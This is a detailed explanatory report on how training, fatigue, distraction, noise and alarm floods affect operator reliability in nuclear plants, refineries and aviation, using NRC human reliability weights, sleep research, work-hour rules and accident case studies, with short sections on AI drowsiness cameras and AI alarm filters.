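Suppose the crew is short of sleep, moderately distracted and unwell, in a hot and noisy room. For detection, the five weights are 2, 2, 1.25, 1.15 and 1.7. Subtracting 1 from each and adding the results gives 3.1, so the formula multiplies the base value by 4.1. The same calculation gives multipliers of 1.76 for understanding, 1.66 for decision and 3.86 for execution.

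| Crew | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Execution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good conditions, recent training** | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 | **0.022** |
| **Short of sleep only** | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.002 | **0.027** |
| **All five bad conditions** | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.004 | **0.042** |
| **Last trained over 4 years ago, otherwise good conditions** | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | **0.20** |
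| **Both the training gap and the five bad conditions** | 0.008 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.013 | **0.22** |

The five bad conditions together roughly double the chance of failure, while the training gap alone raises it about ninefold. Training has the larger effect because understanding and decision account for about nine-tenths of the original risk, and poor training multiplies the probability of failure in each by ten. Fatigue, noise and illness have large weights mainly for detection and execution, where this crew was unlikely to fail anyway.

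Familiarity with the situation, another side of competence, has an even stronger effect because it sets the base values. Without any weights, a routine and simple action has an overall error probability of about 0.002. This probability rises to about 0.69 if the crew has no procedure for the event and no mental model of it, as in an accident like Fukushima.

The ranking is tentative. The effect of illness on understanding and decision looks small partly because nobody has supplied the numbers. If the true weights were 2 instead of 1.1, the crew with all five bad conditions would fail about 6% of the time instead of 4%. That rate is still well below the untrained crew's, but the difference would be a large error in a risk assessment. The example may instead overstate the combined effect of the five conditions, since the row for ill health already includes some of the harm from noise and lost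 sleep.

At least one working condition can affect reliability more than competence does. The method distinguishes general distraction from having to do a second demanding task during a diagnosis, which has a weight of 30 for understanding. For the well-rested, well-trained crew, the second task alone gives an overall error probability of 0.31, which is higher than the training gap produces.

The older SPAR-H method also penalises poor training more than fatigue, but by a smaller margin. For degraded fitness, it multiplies the probability of failure by 5 for both diagnosis and action. For low experience or training, it multiplies the probability by 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. Applied to the method's usual base probabilities, these multipliers give a failure rate of about 5.5% for a crew in degraded condition and about 10% for a poorly trained one. Sleep deprivation could therefore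 multiply the estimated risk by five under SPAR-H, but increase it by a quarter under the newer NRC method.

Licensed US operators retrain in cycles of no more than two years, so they should never have a training gap of more than four years for a listed emergency. For US plants, the NRC lets analysts apply the largest training weight to actions that the plant's training programme omits. The figure of 0.20 is therefore best read as a warning about actions that a plant relies on but does not teach.

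### Adding or multiplying

The formula adds the effects of different weights, while SPAR-H multiplies them. Multiplying the weights in the example would raise the failure probability from 0.042 to 0.056 for the crew with five bad conditions, and from 0.22 to 0.43 for the crew that also had the training gap. Adding implies that fatigue and illness make little difference to people who are already out of practice, whereas multiplying implies that these problems make each other much worse.

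Whether to add or multiply the factors is unsettled. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of human reliability methods, who generally described multiplication as a historical convention and did not defend it strongly. The studies that have examined the question favour adding, but most of the developers thought the factors affect each other, which would be a reason to multiply. Baweja and colleagues also found no support in earlier methods for the NRC's separation of base factors from the rest, and they recommended new experiments on both points.

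The NRC accepts that simply adding the effects of factors may not always give a good estimate when those factors interact. The estimate is therefore least certain when people are tired, ill and short-handed at the same time, which is also when it matters most.

### Assuming that the crew is fit and well trained

In practice, many of these weights never enter a calculation. The method's worksheet has 12 groups of weighted factors, and 11 of them come with a sentence that an analyst may use to record "no impact". Where trained operators act from the main control room, for example, the analyst may write that they are assumed to hold licences and be adequately trained. The suggested wording for staffing is "adequate staffing is assumed", and for distraction it is that the operators direct all their attention to making the reactor safe.

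These sentences are optional, and often reasonable for licensed operators. But a licence shows only that a person met the standard on the day of the test, and the sentence on distraction describes what operators should do. An analyst can use that sentence to justify leaving out a factor whose weight can reach 30.

Mental fatigue, time pressure and stress are the only group without a ready-made sentence, so the analyst has to write a justification. In the feed-and-bleed example, the NRC's analysts recorded no impact on detection and understanding because the action would come early in the accident. This is a good argument about fatigue that builds up during an emergency, but it does not cover an operator who was already exhausted when the shift began.

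As a safeguard, the NRC tells analysts to test how their results change when they include important factors they had left out, even if they had justified leaving them out. A reviewer of a safety case could ask for that test with the sleep-deprivation weight included, to see whether the plant's conclusions still hold when operators are short of sleep.

### Predictions against real crews

Two large studies have compared human reliability predictions with how crews performed in simulators. In the international study, which the NRC published in 2014, 14 crews handled simulated emergencies at the Halden project in Norway, while teams of analysts predicted their performance using more than a dozen methods. In one emergency, a tube ruptured inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator before a deadline. One of the 14 crews missed the deadline in the straightforward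 version, and seven missed it in a harder version where a broken steam pipe hid the usual signs.

The analysts' estimates for the same action differed widely, and several were far too optimistic about the most difficult actions. A second study, published in 2016, used crews at a US plant's training simulator and had more than one team apply the same method, so that differences between methods could be separated from differences between analysts. According to the NRC, the studies showed that differences in how analysts describe the situation are an important source of variation in the results, whichever method they use. The feed-and-bleed example has the same weakness because its result depends heavily on whether the analyst expects hesitation.

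Neither study could confirm the small probabilities that safety cases depend on. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, their true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Simulator tests of this size can show whether analysts correctly identify the hardest actions and the reasons for failure, but they can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

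Both studies also predate IDHEAS-ECA, and their findings about poor guidance for describing situations helped to motivate it, so they are not evidence that it works. In 2019, six analysts tried the method's software on actions involving portable emergency equipment. The NRC states that this exercise was neither verification nor validation, because the analysts skipped the steps in which they would normally study the situation.

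In a more demanding trial, NRC staff then used the method to re-evaluate several of the human failures that contribute most to risk in the agency's plant models, and checked how the new values changed the calculated frequency of core damage. Smith (2025), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, calls the work a good start to a knowledge base and reports that the analysts recommended improvements to the method and its guidance. This kind of trial shows whether the numbers are usable and how much they affect decisions, but not whether real crews fail at the predicted rates.

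Parts of the method are still under development. In November 2025, the NRC asked for public comment in its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025) on the guidance for dependency, the way one human failure makes the next more likely. A crew that misunderstands an accident may get several actions wrong for the same reason. If an analyst treats two such failures as independent and gives each a probability of 1 in 100, the calculated chance of both is 1 in 10,000, when the real chance could be close to 1 in 100.

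### One in ten for answering an alarm

Refineries and chemical plants often skip this kind of analysis and assume a fixed failure probability for operators. Their usual technique, layer of protection analysis, starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. An operator's response to an alarm is normally assumed to fail 1 time in 10. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in 10 years, adding a suitable alarm and an operator to answer it reduces the calculated frequency to once in 100 years.

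The plant can claim the credit only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, and the operator has a written response, training in it and enough time to carry it out. Companies commonly require at least 10 minutes for an action in the control room, and longer if someone has to go out into the plant. EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment, advises against claiming a failure rate below 1 in 100 for any operator action, however simple. The NRC's figure of 0.0082 for feed-and-bleed is slightly more optimistic.

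A fixed credit takes little effort to apply and is hard to manipulate. It also leaves some room for bad conditions, since even the crew with all five problems in the worked example has a failure probability below 0.10. But the crew with the training gap is at 0.20. The credit is therefore cautious for well-trained operators and too generous for others, and refinery operators don't have to pass a test comparable to the annual one for reactor operators.

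The credit also treats each alarm separately, although operators in a serious accident can rarely deal with alarms one at a time. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. A 9-in-10 chance of responding correctly to any one of them would have been meaningless, because the operators had about two seconds for each.

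### The Boeing 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Aircraft manufacturers generally make assumptions about what pilots will do instead of calculating a probability that they will fail. They rate each possible equipment fault by its consequences, and the more serious the fault, the rarer it must be. The rating depends partly on the assumptions about pilots. If pilots can be expected to recognise and correct a fault, it counts as less serious and the equipment does not have to be as reliable.

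Boeing rated unintended activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would quickly notice the nose going down, pull back, and use a procedure they already knew for a runaway stabiliser. The stabiliser is the movable tail surface that the software adjusted. A US congressional investigation found that Boeing had relied on a four-second reaction time, in line with FAA guidance. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic.

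The US National Transportation Safety Board found another weakness in 2019. Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that sensor also set off a stall warning and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings. Unlike the test pilots, who had one clear problem to solve, the airline crews had to work out which of several alarming signals mattered.

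Three airline crews are known to have faced the fault. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, switched off the stabiliser's motor with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit and landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft without knowing what the problem had been, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the fault in March 2019, after Boeing had told airlines about the software. They switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and 157 people died.

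Three flights are too few to give a failure rate, but they are enough to reject the assumption that trained pilots would reliably cope. The NRC's tables would have given analysts reason to doubt that assumption. When key information is misleading, the tables give a base failure probability of 0.3 for understanding and another 0.3 for the decision. Together these make failure about as likely as success, even before any weight for missing training. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to have manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess the effects of failures.

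## How much does fatigue reduce operator reliability?

In the worked example of the previous section, lack of sleep raised a crew's chance of failure from 2.2% to 2.7%. Sleep researchers measure much larger effects in their experiments. After two weeks of four-hour nights, participants miss signals almost as often as someone who has not slept for three days. Both results can be true because a test of attention covers only part of an operator's job, and a crew can fall back on alarms, procedures and colleagues. How well those make up for lost sleep depends on the task.

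### Sleep pressure, the body clock and long watches

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe two processes that control alertness. Pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock promotes wakefulness, most strongly in the early evening and most weakly in the early morning. During the day the two roughly cancel out, so a rested person feels about as alert at 6 p.m. as at 10 a.m. At night, sleep pressure keeps building while the body clock's effect weakens, so alertness falls. An operator who gets up at noon and starts a 12-hour shift at 7 p.m. has been awake for 16 hours by 4 a.m., when the body clock's effect is weakest.

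Monitoring tires people even when they have slept well. In a wartime experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

Naps help tired operators, but not right after they wake. In one experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, 13 men stayed awake for 88 hours except for a two-hour nap every 12 hours. They had far fewer lapses than men who got no naps, but they performed badly just after waking, especially at night. An operator woken from a nap by an alarm would have to handle the emergency in that state.

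### Long days and short nights in the laboratory

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, had the same people drink until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. Both times the participants did a test of hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours awake they did about as badly as at 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe, and after 24 hours about as badly as at 0.10%.

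The editorial *Fatigue* reports a similar experiment, in which people who had got up at about 6 a.m. were at least as impaired after 17 to 19 hours awake as they were at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The number of hours awake needed to match the effect of alcohol depends on the test. soon.works' *Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?* cites a 1999 experiment with 22 people and four tasks, in which it took roughly 20 to 25 hours.

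Few operators stay up for 24 hours, but many sleep too little for weeks. Van Dongen and Dinges report an experiment in which 34 young adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. Every two hours during the day, they took a ten-minute reaction test, on which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group and rose day after day in the other two. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* notes that the six-hour group reached the lapse level seen after one sleepless night, and only the four-hour group reached the level seen after two. People often misquote the result as showing that six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep.

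The participants felt sleepier after the first few short nights, but their sleepiness ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept getting worse. This is a problem for any plant that relies on operators to report when they are too tired to work.

Researchers disagree about whether the effects of moderate sleep loss keep accumulating. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent a week with three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night. Performance declined steadily in the three-hour group, but in the five- and seven-hour groups it declined at first and then levelled off. Neither of those two groups recovered after three nights with eight hours in bed.

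Other experiments confirm that recovery is slow. *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010) studied 159 adults who had five four-hour nights and then one recovery night of up to ten hours. Even ten hours did not bring their lapses of attention back to normal. Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that one day of recovery between two five-day periods of short sleep only partly restored performance. People who have slept badly for weeks do well for the first few hours after a good night, then deteriorate much faster than usual, especially at night. An operator in that condition could pass a fitness check at the start of a shift.

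Sleep loss also impairs some people more than others. *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin, 2004) found that the same people consistently coped well or badly each time they went without sleep. A single weight for fatigue describes an average operator, but a particular night shift may include someone much more vulnerable.

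### Accidents and sleep in shift work

Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled accident and injury records from shift workers in 2003. The risk was about 18% higher on afternoon shifts and 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. On the fourth night in a row, the risk was 36% higher than on the first. Twelve-hour shifts carried about 27% more risk than eight-hour ones. If these effects multiply, a person on a fourth 12-hour night shift has a little over twice the risk of someone on a first eight-hour morning shift.

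These figures come mostly from industrial work, where a mistake injures somebody. Surprisingly, the risk on night shifts peaked around midnight and fell for most of the remaining hours, with only a slight rise between 3 and 4 a.m. People may do less towards morning, so they have fewer chances to hurt themselves. A control-room operator who misses a slow change at 4 a.m. would not appear in such injury records.

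Merrill Mitler and colleagues noted in 1988 that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse and a 1985 incident at Rancho Seco in California all began between 1 and 4:15 a.m. Four hand-picked events can't establish a rate, and they had many other causes.

Most of the evidence from operators concerns how tired they are. Kazemi and colleagues tested 60 petrochemical control-room operators in 2016 and found that mental performance declined over both day and night shifts. In a NASA study, US air traffic controllers averaged 5.8 hours of sleep a day during the working week and only about three before a night shift. Nearly a fifth of those surveyed had made a significant error in the previous year, and more than half of that group blamed fatigue. In a 2023 survey for the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, three-quarters of nearly 6,900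 respondents said they had briefly nodded off at the controls in the previous month. Tired pilots were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

### Are the weights too small?

Under the NRC's weights, sleep deprivation doubles errors in detection and execution but raises decision errors by only 11%. Laboratory results support this pattern. In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 articles on short-term sleep deprivation and found a large effect on lapses of simple attention but a small, statistically insignificant one on the accuracy of reasoning.

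A weight of 2 for detection still looks low for people whose lapses go from rare to frequent. But it is plausible for control room alarms, which stay lit until somebody acknowledges them, so an operator who lapses for three seconds will usually still see them. It is harder to defend for a slow drift that triggers no alarm, or for a fault that an AI filter has hidden.

The table also has a single row for sleep deprivation that doesn't specify a number of hours, so an operator who has been awake for 18 hours gets the same weight as one who has been awake for 40. Separate rows cover disrupted sleep cycles and more than four hours of demanding mental work. If an analyst applies all three rows to the crew in the worked example, the crew's chance of failure rises from 2.2% to 3.7%.

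The weight for decisions is the most doubtful, because tests of reasoning rarely require people to abandon a conclusion. Paul Whitney and colleagues tested this ability in 2015 with 26 people, half of whom had gone without sleep for more than two days. Participants learned from feedback which numbers to respond to, and then the researchers reversed the rule without telling them. Rested people adapted after 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived people were still getting almost everything wrong after 40.

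No plant would knowingly let an operator work after two days awake, so the size of that effect does not apply to plants. But the task resembles the problem a crew faces when its first diagnosis, or an AI's, turns out to be wrong. If sleep loss hypothetically multiplied errors in understanding and decisions by five in such a case, the crew in the example would fail about 10% of the time instead of 2.7%. Nobody has measured this multiplier for licensed crews, though it matters more than any other fatigue figure to a plant that expects operators to catch an AI system's mistakes.

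Good teamwork can make up for some of the reliability lost to fatigue. In a NASA experiment that Clayton Foushee and colleagues published in 1986, ten airline crews flew a simulator after several days of duty and ten flew it after time off. The crews who had been on duty were more tired but flew better. The researchers thought their fatigue was outweighed by having just spent days working together and by talking to each other more. However, ordinary tiredness at the end of a trip is milder than the fatigue caused by a night without sleep.

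Having several operators on shift offers no protection if they are all asleep. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff, including supervisors, had been sleeping or otherwise neglecting their duties for at least five months. The problem was worst on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The reactors stayed shut until 1989, and the NRC fined the company $1.25 million and many of the operators individually. No accident had happened, but sleeping had become an accepted habit, so a risk assessment that treated operators' lapses as independent would have been badly wrong.

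### How much did fatigue matter at Texas City?

Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, the operator at the control panel had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and usually slept five or six hours a night. The US Chemical Safety Board thought that fatigue probably impaired the operators' judgement. During a restart, they pumped liquid into a distillation tower for about three hours without letting any out. A badly calibrated gauge showed the level slowly falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The board also blamed poor procedures, inadequate supervision and a staffing cut that left one person to run three units from the panel.

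The NRC's method, though meant for nuclear plants, gives a rough idea of how much the gauge and fatigue each contributed. With its base values for misleading information, which also fit the 737 MAX crews, a rested crew would fail about 51% of the time, and adding the sleep-deprivation weights raises this to about 58%. On these figures, the gauge accounts for most of the risk of failure. If fatigue instead doubled the chance of error in both understanding and decision, the crew would fail 84% of the time. It is impossible to tell from the accident which estimate is closer, but a rested operator would have been more likely to ask where three hours' worth of liquid had gone.

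### Limits on working hours

The US limits on nuclear workers' hours began as NRC guidelines in 1982. According to *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* (Lochbaum, 2016), the agency added fatigue to its binding fitness-for-duty rules only in 2008, about two decades after it began requiring drug and alcohol tests. The nuclear row below follows eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, as of July 2026.

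| Group | Longest duty | Limit over a week or more | Minimum rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US reactor operator** | 16 hours in 24; 26 in 48 | 72 hours in 7 days; average of 54 a week, or a set number of days off | 10 hours between shifts (8 at some shift changes); 34 hours in a row every 9 days |
| **US passenger airline pilot, two-person crew** | 9 to 14 hours, depending on start time and number of flights | 60 hours of flight duty in 7 days | 10 hours before duty; 30 hours in a row every 7 days |
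| **European airline pilot, two-person crew** | 9 to 13 hours as a rule, depending on start time and number of flights | 60 hours of duty in 7 days | Usually 12 hours at home base, 10 away; 36 hours in a row each week |
| **US refinery operator** | No federal limit | No federal limit | No federal minimum |

The airline limits are shorter for duties that begin at night, which fits the research on fatigue, but the nuclear limits are the same at any hour. The nuclear limits also permit a 16-hour shift. An operator who works one will have been awake for at least 17 or 18 hours by the end, about the point at which Dawson and Reid's participants performed as if they had been drinking.

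The weekly average allows long stretches of heavy work. The nuclear industry originally asked for a 54-hour average over a calendar quarter (Federal Register, 2011), and the NRC settled on six weeks at most. An operator can work four 72-hour weeks in a row if the other two total no more than 36 hours. During the first 60 days of a reactor outage, the average does not apply to operators working on the outage, who need only three days off in every 15. That allows about 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* describes a 60-day exemption that let the Palisades plant in Michigan use these outage limits for some staff. In return, the company promised to limit them to an average of 48 hours a week for two weeks from 19 December 2025.

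The nuclear rules would have forbidden the Texas City schedule of 84 hours a week without a day off. After the accident there, the American Petroleum Institute wrote a voluntary standard for refineries. Its first edition, in 2010, allowed seven 12-hour shifts in a row in normal operation and 14 during outages.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed relaxing some of the agency's fatigue requirements. During events such as severe storms, when staff have to stay on site, plants would follow alternative work-hour limits for up to 60 days, like those the agency approved during the pandemic. Plants would also stop submitting annual fatigue reports but keep the records for inspectors. A supervisor can already waive the hour limits for an individual after a face-to-face assessment, which the eCFR requires within the four hours before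 the extra work begins. The proposal would let more plants do this assessment by video, with a trained person in the room. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes this proposal and a parallel one for very small reactors as a shift towards risk-based fatigue management.

Some countries have instead tightened aviation rest rules. During 2025, India raised pilots' weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and cut the number of night landings they could make. IndiGo, the country's largest airline, had too few pilots ready for the change and cancelled thousands of flights that December. The regulator temporarily exempted it from the night rules. In the US, the FAA announced in 2024 that air traffic controllers would get at least 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before a midnight shift.

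### Do the limits work?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that its work-hour limits are effective, citing a drop in the number of waivers plants have issued since 2009. The drop shows that plants can run within the limits, but it is weak evidence that operators are better rested or make fewer mistakes. Outsiders will also find the trend harder to follow once the annual reports end.

In a 2004 trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that trainee doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule with shorter shifts. A larger trial in six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, found the opposite: doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days with shorter shifts and 79 with long ones. But the shorter shifts also left each doctor with about nine patients instead of seven,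 and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A plant that shortens shifts without hiring more operators could also increase their workload and lose the benefit of the extra rest.

Limits on working hours also can't ensure that operators sleep. On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air Airbus A320 fell asleep on a flight from Kendari to Jakarta in Indonesia with 153 passengers. The captain was taking an agreed rest and had left the co-pilot in control. The co-pilot had month-old twins at home, had just moved house and had slept badly. Controllers called the aircraft and got no answer. The captain woke 28 minutes after the co-pilot's last radio message, found the aircraft off course and corrected it, and the flight landed safely.

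Indonesian investigators recommended regular checks on the cockpit during flight. A second pilot is normally the safeguard against one falling asleep, but in this case both pilots were tired. Plans to leave a single pilot at the controls during cruise would remove that safeguard.

### Cameras that look for sleepiness

AI can also check for fatigue. Most systems use a camera to track a person's eyelids, gaze and head, and sound an alarm if the person looks drowsy. The EU has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024, but to pass its approval test, a system has to catch, on average, only a little over 40% of the cases in which a driver is very sleepy.

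Developers of drowsiness-detection models often report accuracy above 90%, but such figures can come from testing a model on the same people it was trained on. In 2019, Reza Ghoddoosian and colleagues created a harder test using videos of 60 people who were alert, slightly tired or drowsy. Their model correctly classified 65% of the videos of people it had not been trained on, compared with 58% for human observers. Newer models may well do better, but a plant would still need to test them on its own operators under control-room lighting.

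False alarms matter as much as misses because dangerous drowsiness is fairly rare. Suppose an operator is dangerously drowsy in 20 of every 1,000 hours, and a camera detects 90% of those hours but also raises an alarm in 5% of the others. It would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Because nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false, operators would soon learn to ignore them. If the camera detected only 40% of the drowsy hours, it would also miss 12 of the 20.

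Field results from trucks are more encouraging. Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported in 2017 that in-cab alarms reduced drowsiness events by 66%, and by 95% when the employer also received reports. But the cameras that triggered the alarms also counted the events, and a drop in drowsiness events does not establish a drop in crashes.

A camera is best suited to a case like Batik Air's, where both pilots had their eyes shut. It can't detect whether an operator who is awake has stopped taking in new evidence, as Whitney's sleep-deprived participants had. In a safety case, a camera could therefore count as some protection against sleeping on duty, but not against the poor judgement of a tired crew.

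### Quieter nights with an AI aid

A night shift in a nuclear control room includes periodic equipment tests, log-keeping and minor alarms. If AI takes over much of this work, it will remove some of what tires operators but also some of what keeps them awake. Experiments with automated driving suggest that having less to do can make people less alert. In a 2013 simulator study, Dyani Saxby and colleagues found that people became disengaged during a fully automated drive and then reacted more slowly to a sudden hazard than people who had been driving.

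The NRC's method makes little allowance for the effects of long, quiet monitoring. It gives no weight to boredom, and its weight for a sudden jump from a long quiet period to heavy work is only 1.2, which is a placeholder. For detection tasks that need sustained attention, it sets a base error probability of 0.001. Mackworth's participants missed signals at more than a hundred times that rate, although their signals were faint and brief, unlike a plant's alarms.

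Sleepy people make about twice as many execution errors, by the NRC's weights, so giving operators hands-on work before dawn, such as testing safety equipment at 4 a.m., carries risk. Having them diagnose minor alarms before looking at the AI's answer would be a safer way to keep them busy.

An AI aid may also protect a tired operator's performance. In 2011 Juliane Reichenbach and colleagues had people run a simulated process plant with a decision aid, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The aid kept their performance high even when they were tired, and more automation helped more. The tired participants also checked the aid more carefully than they did when rested. This effort came with worse results on a second task and a greater risk of trouble when they had to return to manual control.

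The participants knew they were tired and that researchers were watching them. A single night also differs from months of short sleep, when people stop noticing their own decline. Reactor crews usually do their simulator training and tests during the day. A plant that relies on its night shift to catch an AI aid's wrong diagnosis would need to run some of those sessions at 4 a.m., with crews who have already worked several nights.

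## How much do distraction, noise and temperature reduce operator reliability?

Even a rested crew can miss a fault if the telephone keeps ringing, a pump drowns out the alarm or the air conditioning fails. In a control room or cockpit, distraction is the most serious of these problems, according to the figures risk analysts use. Noise and temperature matter more to staff who work out in the plant, where they may have to open a valve by hand in an emergency.

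### How interruptions cause errors

Someone who is interrupted during a task has to remember to return to it and remember where they left off. In 2014, Erik Altmann and colleagues tested how well 300 people kept their place while repeating a fixed sequence of steps on a computer. Interruptions of about 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of mistake did not increase overall. A phone call lasting a few seconds could make an operator skip a line of a procedure.

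Kara Latorella found a smaller effect in airline pilots in the 1990s. When air traffic control messages interrupted them during simulated approaches, they made on average 53% more errors in the procedure they were following. In a hospital study published in 2010, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 4,000 doses of medicine. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from busier wards or sicker patients.

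In Detroit in August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 dealt with a change of runway while taxiing and never ran the taxi checklist. They tried to take off without extending the flaps, and the alarm that should have warned them had no electrical power. The plane crashed, killing 156 people.

Reactor operators use "place-keeping" to avoid losing their place when interrupted, marking each step of a procedure when they start it and again when they finish. Computerised procedures can do this automatically. Place-keeping works well for written steps, but it doesn't help an operator who is interrupted while working out why a pressure is falling.

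### Doing two things at once

An interrupted operator can return to the first task, but one doing two tasks at once has to divide attention between them. If both tasks require reasoning, they also draw on the same limited working memory. The NRC therefore gives some of these dual tasks much larger weights than interruptions. The ranges run from mild to severe, and a dash means the method assigns no weight.

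| Condition | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distraction by other activity** | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| **Interruption** | 1.15 to 4 | 1.15 to 1.7 | 1.15 to 1.7 | 1.15 to 4 |
| **Second task while watching for a signal** | 2 to 10 | – | – | – |
| **Second task while listening for a signal** | 10 to 20 | – | – | – |
| **Second task while diagnosing a fault** | – | 3 to 30 | – | – |
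| **Several complex, connected decisions at once** | – | – | 5 | – |
| **Second mental task while carrying out steps** | – | – | – | 2.3 |

Frequent or long interruptions raise the chance of failure from 2.2% to 4.1% for the well-rested, well-trained crew in the earlier worked example. This is far below the 31% calculated for a demanding second task during the diagnosis.

The method treats the crew as a unit, so an analyst has to judge whether colleagues would take over the second task from the person making the diagnosis. They don't always do this. In December 1972, near Miami, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. Nobody noticed that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people.

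### The sterile cockpit rule and Northwest Flight 188

To limit distraction, the FAA in 1981 banned airline crews from non-essential activity during taxiing, take-off and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Pilots call this the sterile cockpit rule. It was partly a response to a 1974 crash near Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 72 people. The crew had chatted about used cars and politics during an approach in fog.

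Reports from pilots suggest that essential work distracts them too. In 1998, Key Dismukes and colleagues at NASA studied 107 incident reports in which crews had neglected one task while doing another. Communication was the most common distraction, and in 69% of the reports the crew had neglected to monitor the aircraft or the other pilot. The sample can't show how often distraction causes an incident, because the researchers selected reports that involved it.

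The sterile cockpit rule also doesn't cover cruise, when pilots have the least to do. On 21 October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 took out their laptops at 37,000 feet to discuss a new crew-scheduling system. They missed radio calls for more than an hour and flew their Airbus A320, with 144 passengers, more than 100 miles past Minneapolis. They realised their mistake only when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival time. The aircraft landed safely, and the FAA revoked both pilots' licences. Since 2014, a US rule has barred airline pilots from using personal laptops and wireless devices at the controls during flight.

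The autopilot had flown as instructed throughout, and both pilots said they had been awake. Monitoring failed in a highly automated cockpit with two qualified pilots. The second pilot offered no protection because both were looking at the same distraction.

### Alarm floods

Alarms can also distract operators during an emergency. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. The crew took over two hours to realise that the valve was open, and part of the core melted.

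The flood of alarms was only one cause. A panel light wrongly suggested that the valve had closed, and the crew's training had led them to worry about too much water in the reactor's cooling circuit rather than too little. But the alarms made it harder to find the readings that contradicted the light.

In the NRC's method, an alarm flood changes the base probability instead of adding a weight. An operator following fewer than seven competing signals has a 0.3% chance of missing what matters. This rises to 10% for 11 to 20 signals and 30% for more than 20. A crew that must decipher more than 20 messages also has a 30% chance of failing to understand the situation. If both 30% values replaced the ones in the agency's feed-and-bleed example, the crew's chance of failure would rise from 0.8% to about 51%.

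That calculation is a worst case, because the crew may not need to follow every alarm that sounds. After Three Mile Island, US plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators check a short list of vital measurements, whatever fault caused the alarms. Plants also had to install a display that brings the most important safety readings together. Process industries define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

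### Would an AI assistant remove distractions or add one?

By the NRC's figures, an AI filter that cut 25 competing signals to six would reduce the chance of missing a signal from 0.3 to 0.003. This hundredfold reduction is larger than the benefit of eliminating fatigue or noise. But it depends on the filter keeping the right six signals, and the crew would have little chance of noticing if the filter wrongly removed an alarm.

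When the crew has to question an assistant, the operator must phrase the question, read the answer and decide whether to believe it, all while diagnosing the fault. An analyst could reasonably treat this as a second task. The crew in the worked example fails about 4% of the time if the analyst rates that task as undemanding, with a weight of 3, and 31% of the time if the analyst rates it as highly demanding. Choosing between these ratings would require simulator tests in which the same licensed crews diagnose similar faults with and without the assistant.

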